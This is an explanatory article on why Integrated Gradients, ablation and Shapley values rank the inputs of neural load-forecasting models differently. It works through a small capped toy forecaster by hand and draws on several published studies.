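# Integrated Gradients, ablation and Shapley values: why they rank the inputs of a neural forecasting model differently

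## What it means for an input to matter to a forecast

A neural forecaster is a neural network that predicts future values from the recent history of one or more time series. Grid operators use such networks to predict electricity demand, and retailers use them to plan stock. The predictions come without an explanation, so users ask which inputs mattered. They usually answer this with feature attribution, which gives each input a number, called its attribution, for its share of a prediction or of the prediction's error.

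Three methods are commonly used to measure how much each input matters to a forecast. Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up the forecast's sensitivity to each input along a path, ablation removes an input and measures the change in the forecast, and Shapley values average an input's contribution over all the orders in which inputs could be added. When the inputs are sorted by attribution, the three methods can give three different rankings for the same model and forecast, partly because "matter" can mean several different things.

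### From a window to a forecast

Suppose a model forecasts electricity load, the power that all customers on a grid draw at a given moment. At midnight it receives a window, a table with T rows, one for each past hour, and D columns, one for each variable. It then predicts the load for each of the coming hours, which are called horizons. An input cell is a single entry in the table, such as the temperature at 3 p.m. two days ago. *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (2025) uses typical sizes for this task, with a week of hourly history (T = 168) and forecasts 24 hours ahead.

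Even a short input can contain hundreds of cells. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) assigns Shapley values to single cells, and in one of its experiments, a day of hourly readings on 14 climate variables has 336 cells. Users therefore often want one score for a group of inputs, such as all past hours of temperature taken together.

The columns also differ in how far they reach. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, separate the kinds of input explicitly. In notation close to theirs, the prediction made at time t for τ steps ahead is

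ŷ(t, τ) = f(τ, y[t−k … t], z[t−k … t], u[t−k … t+τ], s).

Here y is the series to be forecast and k is the length of the look-back window. Inputs other than past values of y are called covariates. Those in z are known only up to the present. Those in u, such as the hour, the weekday and public holidays, are known in advance, so they extend into the future. Fixed facts, such as a location, are in s.

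Weather falls between z and u, because nobody knows tomorrow's temperature but a weather forecast can fill the column. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) forecast load on the grid of TransnetBW, an operator in south-west Germany. They had no archive of old weather forecasts, so they filled the column with a reconstruction of the weather that actually occurred. They point out that their accuracy figures are therefore an upper bound on what an operator would get. Using the reconstruction may also overstate how much temperature matters as an input, since no operator has future weather data that accurate.

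### Four meanings of importance

One way to define importance is to define its absence. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) takes this approach and finds that "irrelevant" has several definitions, which agree only under particular assumptions about the data and the model. For a forecaster, four meanings are worth distinguishing.

An input can matter in the sense that the forecast responds to it. It is irrelevant in this sense if changing it never changes the output. Formally, F(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every possible x, where x₋ⱼ is the window without input j and g is some function of what remains. A weaker definition requires the output to ignore input j only for windows close to the present one, and another requires only a zero partial derivative with respect to j at the present window. For smooth functions, irrelevance everywhere implies irrelevance nearby, which implies a zero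 derivative, but neither converse holds. A load forecaster might react strongly to temperature in January and hardly at all on a mild day in May, so a flat response in May would not show that temperature is irrelevant to the model. Raskutti and colleagues place IG under this meaning because its scores depend on the function, the window and a reference point, but not on how the data are distributed.

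The more familiar test of whether an input matters is to remove it and measure the effect. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) treats this effect as the principle behind many attribution methods. The effect can be measured as a change in the forecast or as a change in its error, and the two differ because a forecast may change a lot without becoming any worse. Measuring error also requires the true outcome, which is why Zhao and colleagues call their error-based scores retrospective.

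Another choice is whether to blank the input in the existing model or train a new model without it. Retraining leads to defining the importance of input j as R*₋ⱼ − R*, the lowest average error achievable without j minus the lowest achievable with it.

When inputs duplicate each other, a model can respond to an input it doesn't need. Raskutti and colleagues give the case of two identical inputs, x₁ = x₂, and a model that averages them, f = ½x₁ + ½x₂. The model responds to both inputs. With x₂ held at 0, for example, moving x₁ from 0 to 2 moves the output from 0 to 1. But deleting either column and retraining would not increase the loss, because the remaining column carries the same information. Neighbouring hours of load are similar enough for this to be a practical concern.

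Suppose the forecast for tomorrow evening is 900 MW above some reference level, and a user wants to split the 900 MW among the inputs. When inputs interact or substitute for each other, no experiment can reveal the correct split, so someone has to choose a rule. Shapley values are one such rule. They come from cooperative game theory, where players have to divide a payoff they earned together.

An input's share of the credit is not a reliable guide to how much accuracy a forecast would lose without it. In a chain where X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome, with some noise at each step, X₁ adds nothing to a forecast that already uses X₃. Raskutti and colleagues show that a Shapley value based on predictive error still gives X₁ a positive score, because it averages over cases where X₃ is missing and X₁ is a useful substitute.

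Hertel and colleagues used the German load data to compute Shapley values for Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model that can run with or without covariates. Holidays, temperature and solar irradiance together received just under 11% of the total attribution, and past load received the rest. Yet without these covariates, the model's mean absolute error rose from 156 to 214 MW, an increase of more than a third. The 11% measures the covariates' contribution to the size of the forecasts rather than to their accuracy.

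When people ask which input matters, they often want to know what drives the outcome in the world, which is a question about electricity demand rather than about a model of it. *Marginal Structural Models for Electricity Demand under Treatment-Confounder Feedback* (Jayanetti and Kalia, 2026) distinguishes a forecasting model, which describes demand under the conditions that actually hold, from a causal model, which describes how demand would change if someone set those conditions to other values.

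A forecaster can predict well from inputs that do not cause the outcome. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of wet ground, which helps to predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's, though wetting the ground would not bring rain.

*Causal Inference in Energy Demand Prediction* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2025) found a slight negative correlation (−0.07) between humidity and energy demand in two years of load data from the northern Great Plains, even though humidity adds to the need for cooling and ventilation. The correlation was negative because humidity peaks at around 6 a.m., when most activity has yet to start and demand is low. When the researchers adjusted for the hour and looked only at temperatures above about 75°F, demand rose with humidity, by up to 300 MW between the least and most humid conditions. A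 forecasting model without the hour of day among its inputs could well learn to lower its prediction when humidity rises. An attribution method would then report a negative contribution from humidity, which would correctly describe the model but not the effect of humidity on the need for cooling.

The two readings sometimes give similar results. For daily demand in Ontario, Jayanetti and Kalia estimated the effect of the previous day's temperature at 9.34 MW per squared degree of distance from a comfortable level before adjusting for other weather, and at 9.8 to 10.1 MW after. But they needed a causal analysis to find out that the difference was small. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that the change in a prediction when one alters an input is only an association, and that it indicates a direct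 cause only under conditions that have to be established separately. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) also warns that a feature with a positive importance score may be a cause of the target, an effect of it, or neither.

Attribution methods can measure response, loss and credit, but identifying causes requires other evidence. The methods also match these meanings less closely than the headings above suggest. IG scores, for example, add up to a fixed total, so they divide credit as well as measure response.

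### One forecast or a year of them

A local attribution explains one forecast, while a global attribution describes the model's behaviour over many. The usual way to compute a global attribution is to average the absolute values of the local attributions over a whole test set. Without absolute values, an input that raises half the forecasts and lowers the other half could have an average attribution of zero, because the positive and negative values would cancel.

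Local and global scores can give very different impressions of an input's importance. Over the full test year, the holiday indicator received 4.5% of the attribution in Chronos-2. On Thursday 1 May, a public holiday, it lowered the predicted load, and on 2 May it raised the prediction again, which kept Thursday's low demand from carrying over into the forecast. Hertel and colleagues found that covariates generally contributed a lot on particular days and little on most others. For someone running a grid over a holiday weekend, the local scores are more useful.

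Every local score also depends on a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly imagine the same situation without that cause. The baseline x′ is the input that represents this absence. It might be an all-black image for a photograph, but there is no obvious choice for a week of electricity load. If the baseline is the average value, an input whose value is average today will get a local score near zero, however heavily the model relies on it in general. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes this effect and concludes that a low local score is weak evidence that an input is unimportant.

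Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's version counts the pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Spearman's version equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) for n items without ties, where d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings.

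A small network built by Lu, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Neural network interpretability for forecasting of aggregated renewable generation*, supplies a three-item example. It predicts whether solar output will exceed local demand within the hour. These are the global scores of three of its inputs under IG with an all-zero baseline and under Expected Gradients, a variant that averages over many baselines:

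| Input | IG score | IG rank | Expected Gradients score | Expected Gradients rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous hour's load | 0.758 | 1 | 0.079 | 3 |
| Previous hour's solar power | 0.462 | 2 | 0.228 | 1 |
| Irradiance forecast | 0.336 | 3 | 0.186 | 2 |

Both columns use the same model and data. The two methods agree that solar power ranks above irradiance, but disagree on the two pairs that involve load. Kendall's correlation is therefore (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33, and Spearman's, with rank differences of 2, 1 and 1, is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

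Kendall's measure can exaggerate the disagreement between two methods. With three items it can take only four values, and swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.33. It also ignores the distance between scores. Chronos-2's attribution to past load falls into four periods with shares between 20% and 24%. A second method that shuffled those four would appear to disagree strongly with the first, although a user would learn much the same thing from both.

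### A forecaster small enough to check by hand

Real forecasters are too large for anyone to see where two rankings part company. The following one has three inputs:

F(a, b, c) = min(1, 0.8a + 3.2b) + 0.3c

Here a is the load a week ago, b is yesterday's load and c is temperature. Each is scaled to be 0 at its baseline value and 1 at its value today, so the baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the input is (1, 1, 1). At the baseline, F is 0. At the input, the two load terms sum to 4, the minimum reduces this to 1, and temperature adds 0.3, so F is 1.3. Any method that divides the credit among the inputs therefore divides a total of 1.3.

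The only unusual part is the cap, which limits the effect of recent load on the forecast. Yesterday's load is enough to reach the limit without last week's. The most common building block of neural networks, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A single ReLU can produce the cap, since min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s). Sundararajan and colleagues use the same construction with one input to show that a plain gradient can miss an input that matters.

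With this function, input and baseline, Integrated Gradients, ablation and Shapley values rank a, b and c in three different orders. The weights are deliberately extreme, and milder weights would make the disagreement less visible. Sampling noise and randomness in training don't cause the disagreement, because each of the nine scores is exact and takes a line or two of arithmetic.

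## Integrated Gradients: adding up sensitivity along a path

A neural network's gradient is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input. Each derivative is the rate at which the forecast changes when one input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient saliency ranks the inputs by the size of these derivatives. It takes very little computation because backpropagation, the procedure that supplies derivatives during training, computes all of them in a single backward pass. A common variant, input × gradient, first multiplies each derivative by the input's value, or by its distance from the baseline, to turn a rate into an amount.

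The toy forecaster, F(a, b, c) = min(1, 0.8a + 3.2b) + 0.3c, shows how the gradient can miss inputs that matter. At today's input, (1, 1, 1), the load terms sum to 4, far above the cap of 1, so a small change in a (the load a week ago) or b (yesterday's load) has no effect, though it would at lower loads. This is called saturation. The gradient is therefore 0 for a, 0 for b and 0.3 for c (temperature). By this measure only temperature matters, although recent load supplies 1.0 of the 1.3 by which the forecast exceeds its baseline value.

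A derivative at a single point can also mislead when nothing saturates. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm whose spending on an imported good is the product of the amount it buys, the price in foreign currency and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. Multiplying each change by its derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. The total is too high because each derivative is calculated after the other two quantities have grown.

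### The formula

IG replaces the derivative at one point with its average over a path. The path is the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and the score of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The number α marks a position on the line. At α = 0 every input has its baseline value, at α = 1 it has today's value, and at α = 0.25 it has moved a quarter of the way between them. The integral is the average derivative with respect to input i along the line, and the factor in front is the input's total change. For temperature, multiplying an average sensitivity in megawatts per degree by a change in degrees gives a score in megawatts. In the spending example, the formula gives 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, and these do add up to 86.

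Inputs near their baseline values get low scores because Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's average gradient along the path by the difference between the input and its baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows this effect on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion whose states circle around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables receive little importance near the centre, between the lobes.

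For the toy forecaster, all three inputs equal α along the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The load terms add up to 4α and reach the cap at α = 0.25. Before that point the derivatives are 0.8, 3.2 and 0.3, and after it they are 0, 0 and 0.3. Each input's total change is 1, so its score is simply its average derivative:

- a (load a week ago): 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2
- b (yesterday's load): 3.2 × 0.25 = 0.8
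- c (temperature): 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

IG therefore ranks the inputs b, c, a. The scores of both loads come entirely from the first quarter of the path, where the inputs are far from today's values. An IG score for today's forecast thus depends partly on how the model behaves on inputs that did not occur.

### Why the scores add up

The toy scores sum to 1.3, which is F(x) − F(x′). This property, completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the forecast at position α on the line. By the chain rule,

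g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right.

The proof needs more care for networks with ReLUs, because their outputs have kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere (outside a set of zero volume). In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase function climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Their own proof requires a limit on how steep F can be (Lipschitz continuity), which common networks satisfy. It also requires F to be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

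That last condition can fail. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x, y), which has no partial derivatives where x = y, so IG is undefined when both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Software will usually return scores anyway. For example, a program that computes the maximum as ReLU(x − y) + y and treats the slope of ReLU at zero as 0 gives all the credit to y. The toy forecaster does not have this problem because its path meets the kink at only one point.

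### Computing the integral in steps

For a real network, a program computes the gradient at m points along the line, then multiplies each input's average gradient by the change in that input. Suppose it uses the midpoints of three equal segments of the toy forecaster's path, α = 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Only the first midpoint lies below the cap, so the program counts a third of the path as steep when the true share is a quarter. The table gives the rounded scores for different numbers of midpoints.

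| Midpoints | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.07 | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

A single midpoint repeats the gradient's mistake. Twenty midpoints give the exact scores because five of them, exactly a quarter, lie below the cap.

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′). A user can calculate it without knowing the true scores, by running the model once on the input and once on the baseline. With three midpoints the gap is 0.33, or 26% of 1.3, a clear sign that three are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding steps until the sum roughly matches F(x) − F(x′). They usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to come within 5%, and used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

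The gap measures the error in the sum of the scores, so it can be small even when individual scores are wrong, because an overestimate for one input can offset an underestimate for another. The ranking can also be right when the gap is large, as it is for the toy inputs with three midpoints. Someone who only needs the ranking can double the number of steps and check whether the order changes.

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, made both checks on a neural weather model. Across 50 of its worst predictions, four steps accounted for a median of 96% of the change in the prediction, and using eight steps instead changed the scores and rankings little. For a temperature forecast made during Hurricane Laura in 2020, four steps accounted for 99.42% of the change and 64 steps for 99.99%, and only one pair among the ten highest-ranked inputs swapped places.

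Four steps is very few compared with the original paper. So few may work because the model connects the latest weather state directly to its output, and a single step integrates a linear part like this exactly. Even so, the gap at four steps sometimes exceeded 5%. Lucatelli and colleagues kept four as the default for speed and suggest eight for users with a graphics processor. Their tool also offers a faster method, input × gradient, which amounts to a single IG step at the input itself.

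### The axioms and their origin in cost sharing

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG by its mathematical properties because they did not trust the available tests. When an attribution method did badly on a test, they could not tell whether the fault lay with the method, with the model or with the artificial data that the test had created. They proposed these axioms instead:

| Axiom | Requirement | In the toy forecaster |
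|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If only one input differs from its baseline, and the forecast differs too, that input has a non-zero score | With b and c at 0, raising a from 0 to 1 raises F by 0.8, and a scores 0.8 |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | An input that never affects F scores zero | A humidity input absent from the formula would score 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with identical outputs have identical scores | It makes no difference whether the code uses a minimum or a ReLU for the cap |
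| Linearity | Scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores | One can score the cap and the temperature term separately |
| Completeness | Scores sum to F(x) − F(x′) | 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines have equal scores | If both loads had a weight of 2, each would score 0.5 |

Plain gradients fail sensitivity (a) because of saturation. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a prediction backwards through a network's layers, handle saturation better. But they fail implementation invariance, since they can assign different scores in two networks that always give the same output for the same input.

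Economists had already studied most of these properties in the cost-sharing problem, where several participants each demand some quantity of a service and must divide the total cost, given by F, of meeting all the demands. Sun and Sundararajan showed that attribution can be treated in the same way, with inputs as the demands and completeness as the requirement that the shares add up to the total cost. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's work in 1974 led to a rule in which all demands grow from zero in fixed proportions. At each moment, every participant pays the extra cost caused by the growth in its own demand. This rule is the IG formula with a baseline of zero.

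### Is IG the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that IG is the only path method that satisfies all their axioms. Path methods accumulate derivatives along a route from the baseline to the input. They argued that only path methods satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness together, and that only the straight path used by IG also preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, could satisfy all the axioms too.

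Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the claim about path methods does not hold as stated. The claim relied on a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004, which covers smooth cost functions that never fall when demand rises, and rules under which nobody pays a negative share. A neural forecaster can have kinks, its output can fall as an input rises, and negative attributions are reasonable. Friedman's theorem also leads only to paths on which no input reverses direction. Without his restrictions, a path that doubles back can satisfy the same four axioms.

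For F = xy, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a path could run once anticlockwise around the edge of the unit square, then along the bottom edge and up the right-hand edge to (1, 1). Adding up the derivatives along this path gives −1 to x and 2 to y. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, but a negative score for x makes little sense because raising x never lowers F in the square.

Lerma and Lucas had already found a counterexample to the claim about symmetry. The symmetry axiom applies only to inputs with equal values and equal baselines, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases, follow a curve in all others, and still satisfy the axiom. They call their example artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line. But exact ties are uncommon among continuous measurements such as load and temperature, so symmetry alone does little to restrict how a method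 scores the inputs to a typical forecast.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim about path methods by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no input may receive a negative score if moving inputs from their baselines towards their actual values never lowers the forecast. For smooth functions, the only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are path methods whose paths never backtrack and averages of such methods. The result extends to ReLU networks under a technical condition on the paths. Shapley values also satisfy these four axioms, so singling out IG requires further conditions.

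Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give several sets of conditions that do this. For methods that use a single path without backtracking, symmetry and affine scale invariance are enough. Affine scale invariance means that changing units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't affect the scores. Another set, for attribution methods in general, combines affine scale invariance with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality requires each input's score to be proportional to its value when the forecast depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero.

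In the toy forecaster, proportionality determines how a and b share the credit. If u = 0.8a and v = 3.2b, the capped part of F depends only on u + v. Today u is 0.8 and v is 3.2, so proportionality divides the credit of 1.0 in the ratio 1 to 4. That gives 0.2 to a and 0.8 to b, the same scores as the integral. A user who accepts this way of dividing credit has a good reason to use IG. Another user might think that a deserves nothing, because b reaches the cap alone, or that a deserves more, because it could supply most of the 1.0 if b were missing. Either view is a reason to choose another method.

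Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. Their other characterisations use different principles. One is symmetric monotonicity, which roughly means that if the forecast is always at least as steep in one input as in another, the first scores at least as much per unit of change. Another specifies how to divide credit for products of powers. For F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101, because x₁ makes up 100 of the 101 factors. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

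### Using IG on a forecaster

The formula applies to one output at a time, and a day-ahead load forecaster has 24, one for each hour. Each horizon has its own F and its own map of T × D scores. With a week of hourly history and six variables, each map has 168 × 6 = 1,008 scores and the full day has 24,192, not counting calendar inputs that extend into the future. The scores are signed, so the maps can show, for example, that yesterday afternoon's temperature raised the 6 p.m. forecast and lowered the 3 a.m. forecast.

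The number of gradient passes IG needs depends on the number of steps and horizons, not on the number of input cells. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one horizon with respect to every cell, so 50 steps for each of 24 horizons take 1,200 passes, many of which can run in parallel. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which covers bank stress tests and credit-loss forecasts, describes IG as needing substantially less computation than exact Shapley values. The paper uses IG to explain why a forecast changed between two runs, with the first run's inputs as the baseline. IG requires derivatives, so users who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs cannot use it.

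Because IG is linear, the scores for the day's total load are the sum of the scores for the 24 hourly forecasts. Someone who only needs to explain the total can compute its scores directly, with 50 passes instead of 1,200. However, an input's positive effect at one hour can then cancel its negative effect at another.

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) also reduces a whole forecast to one number, but uses half the sum of the squared predictions, ½Σₕŷₕ². Its derivative with respect to input i is Σₕ ŷₕ × ∂ŷₕ/∂xᵢ. Horizons with large predicted values therefore get more weight, and where the prediction is negative, as is common with standardised data, the sign of the input's effect reverses. The scores still satisfy completeness, but they add up to the change in ½Σₕŷₕ² rather than in the forecast.

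Categorical inputs need different treatment because no day lies a quarter of the way from Sunday to Wednesday. Many networks represent each category by an embedding, a vector of numbers learned during training, and IG can follow the straight line between two embeddings. Adding the scores of the vector's components gives a single score for the weekday or holiday type, and completeness still holds.

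For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero vector as the baseline embedding. It doesn't correspond to any word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. The same may not apply to weekdays, since all seven appear equally often in the training data. Using the embedding of an ordinary working day instead gives the score a clearer meaning, although the points on the path between that embedding and the input's still don't correspond to any real day.

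In *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions*, Mayank, Yogesh and colleagues (2026) applied IG to SIREN, a network for detecting regions where fast solar wind runs into slower wind. These regions can cause geomagnetic storms. SIREN's input table is similar, with 11 measurements at each of 864 ten-minute intervals, so IG produces 9,504 scores per event. They used 128 steps along the path, and the average completeness gap was below 0.01. Averaged over 102 test events, proton density received 24.3% of the attribution and magnetic field strength 21.6%.

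SIREN outputs a probability at each interval, but Mayank and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the logits, the values the network converts into probabilities. The conversion is almost flat near a probability of 1, so gradients of the probability shrink there, much as they vanish above the toy forecaster's cap. The scores add up to a change in the logits, so density's 24.3% share does not mean that it supplied 24.3% of the probability.

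Mayank and colleagues preferred IG to simple gradients because of its axioms, above all completeness. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, so it is no reason to prefer IG to them. The study chose IG over methods based on Shapley values because Mayank and colleagues considered those too computationally demanding for long sequences with many variables. That objection is convincing for 9,504 separate cells, but less so for the study's main result, a ranking of 11 variables. Treating each variable as one group gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations of present and absent variables for each event. An ordinary computer can easily run a network of about 100,000 parameters that many times.

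## Ablation: removing inputs and measuring the change

Ablation compares a forecaster's output with and without an input. It needs no gradients, so it also works on models that users can run but not open. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one input at a time and keeps all the others. For any group of inputs G, the score is

Δ(G) = F(x) − F(x₋G),

where x₋G is today's window with every input in G set to its baseline value. Leave-one-out is the case where G contains a single input. A larger group might contain all 168 past hours of temperature, or everything the model receives about the weather.

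The toy forecaster is F(a, b, c) = min(1, 0.8a + 3.2b) + 0.3c, and its forecast for today is 1.3. Removing inputs gives these results:

| Removed | Forecast without it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| a (load a week ago) | min(1, 3.2) + 0.3 = 1.3 | 0 |
| b (yesterday's load) | min(1, 0.8) + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.2 |
| c (temperature) | min(1, 4) + 0 = 1.0 | 0.3 |
| a and b | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 1.0 |

Leave-one-out therefore ranks the inputs c, b, a, whereas IG ranked them b, c, a. Last week's load scores zero because yesterday's load reaches the cap without it. When removed together, the two loads score 1.0, more than three times as much as temperature. Temperature therefore ranks first when inputs are removed one at a time, but second when the two loads are treated as one group.

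### Why single scores need not add up

The three single scores sum to 0.5, although the forecast is 1.3 above its baseline value. Each score measures how much the forecast changes when one input is removed and the others are kept. Most of the contribution from recent load disappears only when both loads are removed, so none of the single scores includes it. A chart that rescaled the scores to sum to 100% would give temperature 60%, although temperature contributes only 0.3 of the 1.3.

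The sum can also be too large. If F = xy, with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0, removing either input lowers the forecast from 1 to 0. The scores sum to 2, twice the total change. The sum is guaranteed to match the total change only when each input's effect does not depend on the others.

Removing the inputs one after another, without putting any back, does give scores that add up to the total change. In the order a, b, c, the changes are 0, 1.0 and 0.3. In the order b, a, c, they are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. Both sequences sum to 1.3, but yesterday's load (b) gets 1.0 if it is removed second and 0.2 if it is removed first.

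The importance of a group of inputs has to be measured separately. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that even in a linear model, the joint importance of two correlated inputs cannot be worked out from their individual scores. The most reliable check they know of is to remove each pair and retrain the model. This is feasible for six variables, which form 15 pairs, but not for the 1,008 values in a week of hourly data on those variables, which form 507,528 pairs.

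### Ways to remove an input

A network trained on three inputs usually cannot run on two, so something has to replace the missing one. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove inputs, which behaviour of the model to observe, and how to summarise the results. Leave-one-out and Shapley values are both ways of summarising. Two people can use leave-one-out on the same model and get different scores if they remove the input differently.

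The easiest replacement for a removed input is a constant, such as zero or the input's average. These are the same for standardised data, whose average is zero.

Permutation replaces the input with values from elsewhere in the data. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. One shuffles the values of input j across all N examples, leaves the other inputs alone, and measures the increase in the model's error:

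VIⱼ = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with a shuffled value of j)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))].

L is the loss, such as the squared error, and yᵢ is the true outcome. For a forecasting model, swapping a variable's whole history between windows makes sense, because shuffling individual hours would also destroy the daily cycle.

In the toy forecaster, replacing an input with a constant can give a different score from permuting it. With last week's load held at today's value, the forecast changes only if yesterday's load falls below 0.0625. Setting yesterday's load to zero lowers the forecast by 0.2. But if yesterday's load was above 0.0625 on every other day in the data, permuting it changes nothing, so it scores zero, the same as last week's load.

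Permutation uses real values of an input but can combine them with values of other inputs that would never occur alongside them. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) therefore call unrestricted permutation flawed and propose alternatives in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*.

Some networks make removal easier. Some have a gate for each input, a number that multiplies the input's values, so setting the gate to zero removes the input. Developers can also replace inputs with a placeholder at random during training. Covert and colleagues point out that the model then learns to treat the placeholder as a missing value rather than a real zero. The earlier comparison of Chronos-2 with and without covariates was also straightforward because that model can run either way.

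The remaining option is to train a new model without the input. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. A variant permutes the input's values before retraining, which makes the input useless for prediction but keeps the number of inputs the same.

### What the model uses and what it could do without

Replacing an input with a constant, permuting its values or closing its gate masks it in an existing model, so these methods measure how much that model uses the input. Retraining without the input measures how much accuracy any model of the same kind would lose without that information. Covert and colleagues note that the retrained models' predictions are not based on the original model at all. With the two identical inputs described earlier, for example, masking either one can change the forecast, but retraining without it does not reduce accuracy.

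Hooker and Mentch derived formulas for the permutation and retraining scores of a linear model fitted by least squares. With squared error as the loss, permuting input j, which has coefficient βⱼ and mean x̄ⱼ, raises the total error by 2βⱼ²Σᵢ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² on average. Retraining without the input raises the error by about βⱼ²Σᵢδᵢⱼ², where δᵢⱼ is the part of the input that the other inputs cannot predict. If the input has a correlation of 0.9 with one other input and none with the rest, that part contains 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its variance. Its retraining score is therefore 19% of what it would be without the correlation, while its permutation score stays the same.

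The gap can be wider with more flexible models. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five of the inputs had a weight of 1, and the correlation between two of those five varied. When all the inputs were independent, permutation gave the same ranking for linear models, random forests and small neural networks. When the correlation was 0.9, permutation in the forests and networks ranked the correlated pair above the other inputs with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Retraining lowered the pair's importance instead. They attribute the high permutation scores to the models' erratic behaviour on combinations of values absent from the training data.

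A similar disagreement appeared in real data on hourly bicycle rentals, using a random forest with 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high when it was permuted without retraining the model, but low when the model was retrained on the permuted data, probably because the other inputs carried much of the same information. Someone choosing inputs for a new model could reasonably drop temperature, but someone worried about a faulty thermometer would need to know how heavily the existing model relies on temperature.

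*Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* draws the same distinction between retraining and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026) explain that ablation with retraining measures how informative a set of inputs is for a class of models, whereas SHAP attributes predictions within one trained network. They trained a neural network to estimate how weather systems too small for a coarse climate model to resolve carry heat, moisture and momentum up and down over the Gulf Stream region. The network estimates these flows from the state of the atmosphere at the same moment rather than forecasting them, but the question of which inputs matter is the same.

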